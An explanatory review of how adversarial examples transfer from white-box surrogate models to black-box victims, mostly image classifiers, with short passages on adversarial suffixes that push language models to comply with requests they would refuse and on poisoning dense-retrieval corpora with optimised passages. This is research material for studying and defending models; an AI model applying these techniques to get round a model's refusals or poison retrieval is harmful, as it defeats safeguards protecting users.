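# Transfer of adversarial examples from white-box to black-box models: image classifiers, language models and retrieval systems

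## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input optimised, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. It transfers when it also causes a failure in a second model whose parameters were not used to create it. Researchers first measured transfer in image classifiers, and have since looked for it in language models and in systems that retrieve text for search and question answering. Transfer matters for security because companies that run commercial models usually keep the parameters secret, but an attacker can prepare an example on a publicly downloadable model and then try it on a commercial one. Transfer also bears on what models learn, since two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to fail on the same input.

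### How a gradient yields an adversarial example

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It predicts the label with the highest score. A loss function, L(x, y), measures how badly the scores for an image x fit its true label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives y almost all of the probability, and large when it gives y very little. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and changes the pixels so that the loss rises.

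The attacker also accepts a limit on the change, because an image altered beyond recognition proves nothing. A common limit, ε, is the most by which any single pixel value may move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe under that limit, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only its direction at each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. In the best-known illustration of this method, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed a classifier's label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

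Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why so small a change matters. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero, and when the weights are of similar magnitude it typically moves the score by only about ε·m·√n, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so in a linear model the chosen pattern moves the score nearly 400 times as far as noise typically does.

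Neural networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Most attackers therefore take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result to keep the total change within the limit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews and benchmarks more than a hundred attacks. It limits the change to each pixel to at most 16 on the 0–255 scale and uses ten steps of 1.6 for untargeted attacks.

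### Source, victim and access

Computing these gradients requires the model's parameters. An attacker who knows them has white-box access, while one who sees at most the model's outputs has black-box access. Definitions of the black-box attacker vary slightly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as someone who can observe only the model's outputs, while Wang and colleagues also include an attacker who has no contact with the model.

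The attacker optimises the example on the source model, or surrogate, and then tries the finished example on the victim model. Much of the literature calls the victim the "target model", which can be confusing because "targeted" already has another meaning. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks one output that the attacker picked in advance. For an altered image x′, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) requires the predicted label to differ from the true label y in an untargeted attack and to equal a chosen label y* in a targeted one. Targeted transfer is harder because the victim has to make one particular mistake out of hundreds of possible ones.

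A transfer attack is one way to attack a model whose parameters are unknown. The attacker finishes the example without using the victim's outputs. The other methods query the victim repeatedly and adjust the example based on its outputs. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the image, reads the victim's numerical scores, keeps the changes that bring the victim closer to an error, and repeats. A decision-based attack does the same using only the predicted label. Both can succeed without a source model, and their success does not show whether a second model would fail on the same input.

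Some attacks combine transfer with queries to the victim. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers queried a commercial classifier for labels, trained a substitute model on those labels, and built adversarial examples against the substitute. Those examples did transfer, though from a source trained to imitate the victim. A less obvious case is an attacker who makes many examples on the source, tries them all on the victim and reports the best. This attacker uses the victim's outputs to choose the example, even without using its gradients, so the resulting success rate is not comparable with the rate for a single example fixed beforehand.

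### Language models and retrievers

A language model takes in text as tokens, most of which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, and passes these vectors through its layers. It then outputs, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An attacker with white-box access can define a loss on those probabilities, for instance one that is low when the model is likely to begin complying with a request it would normally refuse. The attacker can then search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that lowers this loss when appended to the prompt.

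A dense retriever ranks the passages of a large collection by how well they match a query. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a widely used one. They cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, and a passage encoder E_p turned each into an embedding of 768 numbers, in advance and once only. When a question arrives, a second network, the query encoder E_q, turns it into a vector of the same length. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two vectors, that is, the sum of the products of their matching entries:

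sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, with k usually between 20 and 100. It is trained to give passages that answer a question higher scores than other passages, so a question about a "bad guy" can find a passage about a "villain" even if they share no keywords. An attacker who can add text to the collection, as anyone can on an open wiki or forum, can insert adversarial passages, which are optimised to score highly for many queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) named this corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*.

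Attacks use gradients differently on images and text. In an image, the attacker can shift a pixel's value slightly along the gradient. Image files store whole numbers, so the shift is not perfectly continuous, and Wang and colleagues advise saving adversarial images in an ordinary format before testing them. In text, the attacker can only swap one token for another, whose embedding may be far away in a direction that the gradient describes poorly, so the attacker uses the gradient to suggest promising swaps. The limits also differ. An altered image should still look like the original, whereas a suffix or an inserted passage may be gibberish, and the attacker restricts its length and, for passages, their number.

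Failure also takes a different form in each setting. A classifier fails by assigning a wrong label, which a program can check against the true one. A language model fails by giving an unwanted answer, and a person or another model must judge whether a given answer counts. A retrieval system fails by ranking an adversarial passage among the first k results for a query. The passage must outscore all but k − 1 of the other passages, so the same passage with the same score may appear in the results for one collection but not another. Zhong and colleagues measure a top-k success rate, the share of queries for which at least one adversarial passage is among the first k results.

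### Measuring transfer

Researchers usually present transfer results in a table with source models as rows and victim models as columns. Each cell gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended failure. The diagonal cells, where the source and victim are the same model, show white-box success, and the other cells show transfer.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 images that all fool the source model, and 40 of them also fool the victim, so the reported transfer rate is 40%. The attacker then adds random noise of equal size to the same 100 originals, and the victim mislabels 5. About 5 of the 40 failures are therefore due to the images being changed at all, and the other 35 or so are due to the direction of the change, which was computed on the source model. If the noise had fooled the victim on 38 images, the same 40% would show a fragile victim and hardly any transfer.

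Real tables need that comparison. Liu and colleagues took 100 photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly and made untargeted adversarial versions on each classifier in turn. They measured the size of a change by the root mean square deviation, a kind of average over all pixel values, and kept it near 23 on the scale from 0 to 255. They also tested Gaussian noise of about that size. For three of the five models, these are the percentages of images that the victim mislabelled:

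| Source of the change | Victim: ResNet-152 | Victim: VGG-16 | Victim: GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 81 | 89 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Random noise | 17 | 26 | 33 |

Transfer here is strong but not symmetric. Images made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, compared with 61% in the other direction. Part of that gap is unrelated to the attack, because GoogLeNet also mislabelled a third of the images under plain noise, about twice the share for ResNet-152. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also reports asymmetric transfer for models that match images with captions.

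The choice of source images can affect transfer as much as the choice of target model. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, started from 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same limit as their attacks, changed at least one model's prediction for about half of these images. Transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% between two random samples of 1,000 of these images. A gap of a few points between two attacks tested on different images is therefore weak evidence that one transfers better.

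For text, the matching control is a string of random tokens as long as the suffix, or an ordinary passage inserted in place of the optimised one. Without this control, a reader cannot tell whether the optimisation had any effect on the victim model.

A transfer rate also means little without the size of the change. When Liu and colleagues used much smaller changes, with a deviation between 1.2 and 1.6, the images still fooled their source model every time, but no other model mislabelled more than 16% of them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, doubled the pixel limit from 8 to 16. The number of images that fooled their source model rose by less than 1%, because nearly all that could do so already did, while the number that transferred rose by more than 20%. White-box success saturates at small changes, so it is a poor guide to transfer.

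Measured transfer also depends heavily on how failures are counted. Kurakin and colleagues scored the same attacks in two ways. The first score is the share of images fooling the source that also fooled the victim. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this the fooling rate and write it Q/P. The second is the victim's error rate on every image the attacker produced. For two copies of one network trained from different random starting values, an attack that pushed images towards the source's least likely label scored 13% by the first method and 32% by the second. The error rate includes images that the victim would have mislabelled anyway, and this network was wrong on about 22% of unaltered photographs. To avoid this problem, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*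 (2023) starts from 5,000 images that every victim classifies correctly.

The first count is also incomplete, because it leaves out the attempts that failed on the source. If the attacker in the invented case had tried 160 images to get the 100 that fooled the source, and none of the other 60 fooled the victim, the rate per attempt would be 25%, not 40%.

The transfer rate also depends on how strictly success is defined. For another attack between the same two networks, Kurakin and colleagues found a rate of 46% when the top label only had to be wrong, and 15% when the true label had to be missing from the top five. In retrieval, the strictness depends on k, since a passage ranked twentieth counts as a success at k = 20 but not at k = 10.

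## First measurements in image classifiers

Transfer first came to light in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), in which Szegedy and colleagues asked how small a change could make a classifier give an image a label of their choosing. They took an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest suitable change r:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

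Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues chose the outcome in advance and made the change as small as they could, whereas the later fast gradient sign method sets the size of the change.

Finding the true minimum is impractical for a neural network, so they solved an easier problem:

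minimise c · ‖r‖ + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss L is now measured against the wrong label l, so it falls as the classifier moves towards predicting l. The constant c sets the penalty for changing the image. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, and if c is too small, the image is classified as l but changes more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a value between these extremes. For each value they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps every variable within a set range. This procedure would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the changes they found are only approximately the smallest.

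An example made this way lies just across the source model's boundary between two labels, so it is a poor candidate for transfer. A second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still label the image correctly.

### Two experiments on handwritten digits

The transfer tests used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. One experiment compared a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to a smaller one with two hidden layers of 100 units each. Examples made for the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% on the smaller one, while examples made for the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% on the larger one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the smaller network, even though it was larger than the adversarial changes, which had a root mean square of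 about 0.06. The size of the changes alone therefore does not explain the errors.

The other experiment varied the training data. Szegedy and colleagues split the training set into two non-overlapping halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for one network misled the other only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes by about two thirds, to an average size of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. The minimal changes had evidently pointed in a direction that also harmed the second network, but most were too small to mislead it.

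These rates are lower than later accounts suggest. Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the finding by writing that other classifiers "often" misclassify the same example, which overstates rates of 5.9%, 6.6% and 20.3%. The rates were still well above those for noise, even between networks trained on entirely different images. That is hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one network's training.

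An attack that fits its source model closely can still transfer less well to other models. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step attack on the network ResNet-50 fooled it on 99.6% of images and fooled a second network, VGG-16, on 36.5%. An attack with a single large step fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but VGG-16 on 54.6%. Part of the reason may again be the size of the perturbation, because the single step changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, while ten small steps can partly cancel each other.

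Practical image classifiers of the time relied on convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, but the 2014 transfer tables covered only small networks without them. Szegedy and colleagues also made adversarial examples for much larger networks, including some trained on ImageNet photographs, but did not tabulate transfer between those networks. When Liu and colleagues studied transfer at that scale, they noted that most earlier work had used small datasets.

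### An earlier use of substitute classifiers

The idea of attacking a stand-in model predates these experiments. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces attacks on machine learning back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of an email could get it past a linear spam filter. Security researchers had a practical reason to consider attackers with incomplete knowledge, since developers do not usually publish their spam and malware filters.

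In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues simulated attacks on classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. The attacker knew which keywords the victim classifier counted and what type of classifier it was, but did not have its parameters or training data. The attacker therefore collected 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the victim, used the victim to label them, and trained a surrogate classifier on those labels. The attacker then used the surrogate's gradient to choose which keywords to add.

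Files altered in this way evaded the victim almost as often as files altered with full knowledge of it. This held for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, and for small neural networks. The neural networks were harder to attack, even with full knowledge, because their output was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the attacker had no gradient to follow. Adding a term to the objective that pulled each file towards known harmless ones largely overcame this.

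Biggio and colleagues also made larger changes than were needed to cross the decision boundary. They argued that an attack that barely crosses it fails as soon as the defender shifts the threshold slightly, so the attacker should aim for an error the classifier makes with high confidence. They suggested training several surrogates and averaging their outputs, an early form of the multi-model optimisation that researchers later applied to images.

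The PDF study showed transfer between surrogates and victims of the same type, trained on different data. Biggio and Roli, who both helped write it, credit it more broadly with the first test of transfer between learning algorithms. The study did not test transfer on images. In its one image example, an attacker with full knowledge of a linear classifier gradually altered a 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7.

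### Training a substitute by querying the victim

Szegedy and colleagues trained both of their networks on labelled digits from one large collection. Someone attacking a commercial service may have no comparable collection, and labelling one is expensive. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using the victim model to label the attacker's data. Their attacker can submit any input but sees only the predicted label, without probabilities.

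The attacker begins with a small set of plausible inputs, for example ten images of each digit, and chooses a network design that suits the task. The attacker sends the images to the victim, records its labels and trains a first substitute on them. With so few images the substitute is poor. The attacker therefore makes a new image from each existing one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

F_c(x) is the substitute's output for c, the label that the victim gave to x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but here it is used to choose queries to send to the victim. It moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where extra labels should be most informative about the victim's decision boundaries. Substitutes trained on Gaussian noise queries failed to learn, probably because noisy inputs do not resemble digits.

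The victim labels the new images, the attacker retrains the substitute from scratch on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute, whose parameters are all known, and sends them to the victim.

Papernot and colleagues first tested transfer on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. Starting from 150 images in the MNIST test set, they trained a substitute that reached only 81.20% accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made using the substitute. They then repeated the experiment starting from 100 digits they had drawn by hand on a laptop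 trackpad. The new substitute reached only 67.00% accuracy, but MetaMind's classifier still misclassified 78.72% of the examples made using it. Overlap between the attacker's images and the classifier's training data therefore explains little of the result.

They repeated the attack on Amazon's and Google's services, again using MNIST classifiers trained through their own accounts. Their substitutes included both neural networks and logistic regression, a simple model that computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 adversarial digits that each victim misclassified.

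| Queries to the victim | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

The refinements in the middle row save queries. After three rounds, the attacker stops doubling the set and makes new images from a random sample of 400 existing ones. Over ten rounds, this sampling would cut queries from 102,400 to 3,600. The attacker also reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push the images out of the valid range.

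### What the hosted victims can and cannot tell us

Headlines such as "96.19% against Amazon" are easy to misread, because the attacked models were digit classifiers that ran on Amazon's and Google's computers but were trained on data the researchers supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes this distinction for Google. It attacks Cloud Vision, a ready-made classifier trained on large amounts of Google's own data, whereas the service in the earlier attack expected customers to supply theirs. Biggio and Roli add that such attackers always know something about the target. Someone who knows that a classifier recognizes digits also knows roughly what its training data looked like, and that its inputs are pixels.

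The changes were also large. All the percentages for the three services come from the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 77 on the 0–255 scale, nearly five times the limit of 16 common in later work on photographs. People can still read the digits, which are mostly plain black and white, but the changes are much easier to see than those of 2014, which were barely visible. Larger changes again transferred more often. On a victim that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, raising ε from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the transfer rate of one substitute's examples from 22.35% to 85.22%.

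Their error rates include the 5% to 8% of digits that the victim model would have misclassified without any attack, and they report no control with random noise. Random disturbance is unlikely to explain most of an 80% or 90% error rate, but a small difference in error rate between two of these victims means little.

In other tests, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes of nine designs against one local victim and made examples with ε = 0.4. Examples from the substitute with the same design as the victim transferred best, at 75.74%. The others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%, and the three without convolutional layers had the lowest rates. They describe the effect of the design as limited. That fits their results at larger ε, where the other eight levelled off between about 72% and 80%, better than their results at ε = 0.4, where the best and worst designs differed by more than 30 points.

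A substitute's accuracy was a poorer predictor of its transfer rate. On a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, which the researchers also trained locally, substitutes with accuracies of about 60% and 71% gave transfer rates between 64.24% and 69.03%, and the less accurate one did at least as well as the others. The attacker needs a substitute whose gradient points in a direction that makes the victim misclassify, and a model can have such a gradient even if it gets many ordinary images wrong.

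Later methods for training substitutes, described in *PRADA* (2018), raised transfer by 29 to 44 percentage points over earlier ones in the same tests. The paper also showed that an attacker who sees the victim's probabilities gets better transfer than one who sees only labels. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the victim without a substitute. Their score-based attack estimated the victim's gradient from its confidence scores and had a significantly higher success rate than an attack through a substitute, but it needed many queries. Estimating the full gradient once for one large ImageNet classifier would take 536,406 queries, so they estimated it for a few pixels at a time. By contrast, an attacker with a trained substitute can make any number of further examples without querying the victim.

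### When transfer beats a direct attack

In tests of defences, Papernot and colleagues found cases where adversarial examples computed on a substitute model fooled the victim more often than examples computed on the victim itself. They trained a digit classifier on both ordinary and adversarial examples, with ε = 0.15 in training, and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples computed directly on this classifier fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples from a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time.

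They attribute this to gradient masking. The defence had made the classifier's output flat close to each training image, so its gradient there gave an attacker little help, but the classifier still made errors further out. The substitute had not gone through the same training, and its gradient still pointed towards those errors. They saw the same effect with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from another network's probabilities instead of hard labels. Distillation stopped the fast gradient sign method when they applied it directly to the defended network, but failed against examples from a substitute.

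Training with larger changes did largely stop transfer. When the defender used ε = 0.3 in training, the substitute's examples at ε = 0.3 succeeded only 1.31% of the time. At ε = 0.4 they succeeded 10.30% of the time, and the direct attack was again stronger, at 29.56%. Transfer therefore depends on how the victim was trained, and a victim may withstand a direct one-step attack only because its gradient is not useful to the attacker.

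### Transfer between different kinds of learner

The networks in the 2014 experiments worked on similar principles. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between quite different learning methods. They used neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, while a nearest-neighbour classifier gives it the label of the most similar training image.

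A decision tree has no gradient to follow, so the attack finds the branch that leads to the image's label, looks for a nearby branch that ends in a different label, and changes only the pixels whose tests separate the two. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the attack replaces the abrupt choice of the closest training image with a smooth weighting over all the training images, which has a gradient.

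They first measured transfer between models of the same type, training five models per method on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and for neural networks the lowest rate was 49%. The other three methods showed weaker transfer. The 94% and 49% figures were measured at ε = 0.3 and are much higher than the 5.9% that Szegedy and colleagues found when they used minimal changes to the images and tested transfer between networks trained on disjoint data.

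Results varied widely between methods. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. The support vector machine was linear, so both it and logistic regression draw straight boundaries, which makes the first figure less surprising than the different names suggest. Amazon's documentation later showed that its service also used logistic regression, which probably explains why such a simple substitute did so well there with 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method.

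Across all the sources, the decision tree was the most vulnerable victim, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and the neural network was the most resistant, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Majority voting helps only if the models fail on different inputs, and a committee of all five still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made on logistic regression.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make all the changes in this comparison similar in total size, about 11.5% on their measure, but their attack on trees produced changes of only 1.05%. The low transfer from trees may therefore be due more to the small size of the changes than to anything particular to trees. The paper also reports no random-noise control for this experiment, so the tree's errors on examples transferred from other models may simply reflect sensitivity to any change in its input.

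The same study found that some methods make much better substitutes than others. After ten rounds of queries, neural network substitutes agreed with most victims on 77% to 83% of test digits, but agreed with a decision tree on only about 48%. Support vector machine substitutes agreed with another support vector machine on 79.80% of digits, but with neural networks and logistic regression on only 12%, little better than guessing among ten labels. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's method would therefore do better to start with a neural network or logistic regression than with a support vector machine.

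## Targeted examples and optimisation over several image models

These early studies count any wrong label from the victim as a successful transfer, but an attacker may need one particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues measured how much harder that is to transfer, using the same five classifiers and 100 photographs as in their untargeted tests. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels. For each photograph, the researchers picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct.

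### A chosen label rarely transfers from a single source

For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the source network gives to the target label. They ran 100 steps of Adam, an optimiser that scales each step according to the recent size of the gradient. They controlled the size of the change to the image through the step size rather than a penalty.

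The network used to make the images always gave them the target label, but other networks did so only 0% to 4% of the time. Untargeted images with changes of about the same size had left other networks only 5% to 39% accurate, so the attacks usually caused errors on other networks but almost never the specific error the attacker wanted. Larger changes did not help. When the root mean square deviation rose from about 23 to about 31, other networks still gave the target label only 0% to 5% of the time.

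When two of the networks both mislabelled an untargeted image made on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. With 999 wrong labels available, that is far more than chance would produce. A few labels turned up repeatedly, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "prayer rug", perhaps because the attack covers an image with fine patterns. These shared errors don't help an attacker who wants a different label, such as "window screen".

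The one-step gradient attacks failed even on the source network, where they reached the target label at most 1% of the time. A single step can only move the image along one line, and that line crosses few labels. Liu and colleagues mapped the predictions for one photograph across a plane of possible changes and found that no network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 labels.

### One loss for four networks

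Liu and colleagues guessed that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. They therefore optimised each image on four of the networks together and kept the fifth as the victim. Their objective for a targeted attack was:

minimise −log( α₁·J₁(x′) + α₂·J₂(x′) + … + αₖ·Jₖ(x′) ) + λ·d(x, x′)

Here Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i gives to the target label for the altered image x′, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. d(x, x′) is the size of the change, and λ sets its penalty. The experiments used four networks (k = 4), with every weight set to 1/4 and λ set to 0. At each step, the attack computed a separate Adam update for each network and added the four together. Because Adam rescales each update, a network with small gradients still contributed about as much as the others.

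The table compares this method with attacks on a single source, for which it gives the range over the four possible sources. The root-mean-square change was about 31 for the targeted images in both columns. For the untargeted images, it was about 23 with one source and about 17 with four.

| Victim | Targeted success, one source (%) | Targeted success, four sources (%) | Accuracy left by untargeted images, one source (%) | Accuracy left by untargeted images, four sources (%) |
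|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5 | 38 | 19–39 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2 | 43 | 13–38 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2 | 46 | 17–34 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 1–2 | 24 | 19–21 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1 | 11 | 5–18 | 5 |

Since the targeted changes were equally large, the rise from at most 5% to between 11% and 46% must come from the additional source models. Larger changes don't explain the untargeted gain either, because four sources did more damage with smaller changes. This gain is least clear for GoogLeNet, because examples made on VGG-16 alone had already reduced its accuracy to 5%.

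Similarity between the source models and the victim probably explains part of the targeted result. The three highest success rates came when the victim was a ResNet, and in each case two other ResNets were among the sources. GoogLeNet, which had no closely related model among its sources, had the lowest rate.

The four source networks gave the target label at rates from 63% to 99%, whereas a single source network had reached 97% or more at the same size of change. The objective depends on the average probability of the target label, so it does not require every network to give that label. If three networks assign the label a probability of 1 and the fourth assigns it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. Raising the fourth network's probability can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.29.

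Using several source networks also did not help one-step targeted attacks, which still succeeded at most about 1% of the time. The method needs repeated steps as well as several networks.

### A test on a commercial classifier

Liu and colleagues then submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service. They did not know its models or training data, and they had not queried it to build a substitute. This was a harder test than the earlier attacks on hosted digit classifiers, whose training data the attackers had supplied.

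Of the targeted images made on four networks, 18% received labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Labels unrelated to the true content appeared for 76% of the four-network images and 57% of the VGG-16 images. The viaduct image received the labels "window", "wall", "old", "decoration" and "design".

Clarifai used different labels from ImageNet, so the researchers had to judge whether an answer was close to the target, and they call this measure subjective. Judges could disagree, for example, about whether "window" matches the target "window screen". The images made on four networks were also changed more than those made on VGG-16, with a root mean square change of about 31 compared with about 24. The earlier tests suggest that the larger change alone would not have made the target label transfer, but it may explain some of the difference between 76% and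 57%.

### Gradients that differ and boundaries that align

Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients on the same images to see why using several sources might help. They measured the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average cosine for each pair of networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were nearly at right angles, but they still overlapped more than random directions would. Two random directions among 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in size, and positive and negative values would cancel in an average over many images.

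The networks looked much more alike at a larger scale. The researchers moved a photograph of an anemone fish across the plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it, and recorded each network's prediction at every point. The regions in which the five networks still classified the image correctly had closely matching boundaries. All five were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so a change computed on VGG-16 quickly moved the image out of the correct region on every network.

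Only VGG-16 had a small hole inside the correct region, where it mislabelled the image and the other models did not. An attack that stops in such a hole will fool only its source model, which may explain why very small changes succeed on the source but barely transfer. This evidence comes from one photograph and one plane, so it does not show how common such holes are.

A second plane was drawn through a targeted image made on the four networks other than ResNet-101. In this plane, the regions that those four networks assigned to the target label matched well. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. A targeted image therefore has to land near the middle of the shared region to work on a network that was not used to make it.

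### How a shared loss filters out peculiarities

If the attacker uses only VGG-16, the loss is close to zero in any region where VGG-16 gives the target label. The optimiser can settle there even if other networks give a different label, because the loss doesn't depend on their outputs.

Optimising over four networks penalises images that only one of them classifies as the target. If one network gives the target label a probability of 1 and the other three give it 0, the average is 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. The optimiser can lower the loss further only by changing the image so that at least one other network also gives the target label some probability. The loss is lowest when all four give the label a high probability, and an image that achieves this is less likely to depend on an accident of one network's training.

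The gradients undergo a similar filtering at every step. Each network's gradient can be split into a part that all the networks share and a part of its own. When the attacker averages the gradients, the shared parts reinforce each other, while the individual parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Suppose all gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine of ρ. The average of k gradients then has this cosine with the gradient of a network outside the set:

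ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.02, a typical value in the measurements above, one source gives 0.02, four give about 0.04 and 64 give about 0.11. Adding more sources cannot raise the value above √ρ, or about 0.14. These numbers are small, but the effect builds up over many pixels and steps.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared the procedure to training a model. The image corresponds to the model, the source networks to its training data, and transfer to a new network to performance on new data. An image optimised on one network overfits to it, much as a model overfits to a training set that is too small.

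Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the comparison into a bound. They consider untargeted attacks, so the attacker wants a high loss. Let E(x) be the average loss over the source networks, and P(x) the average over all the networks that the same kind of training could produce. The attacker finds the image x̂ that maximises E, but would prefer the image x* that maximises P. The shortfall is:

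P(x*) − P(x̂) = [P(x*) − E(x*)] + [E(x*) − E(x̂)] + [E(x̂) − P(x̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x̂ maximises E. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between E and P over all images, so the shortfall is at most twice that gap. Yao and colleagues show that using more sources, and more varied ones, tightens the bound.

The argument assumes that the victim model resembles a random draw from the same population as the source models. Four networks of similar design can share a peculiarity of that design, and averaging over them will preserve it. GoogLeNet's rate of 11% is consistent with this explanation, although one network is not enough to confirm it.

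### Other ways to avoid overfitting to the source

Two other methods from the same period reduce overfitting even when the attacker has only one source. Dong and colleagues added momentum, so that each step follows an accumulated gradient instead of the latest one:

g_new = μ·g_old + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, then moves the image by a fixed amount in the direction of sign(g_new). With μ = 1, their preferred value, g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far, so directions that recur build up and those that change from step to step tend to cancel.

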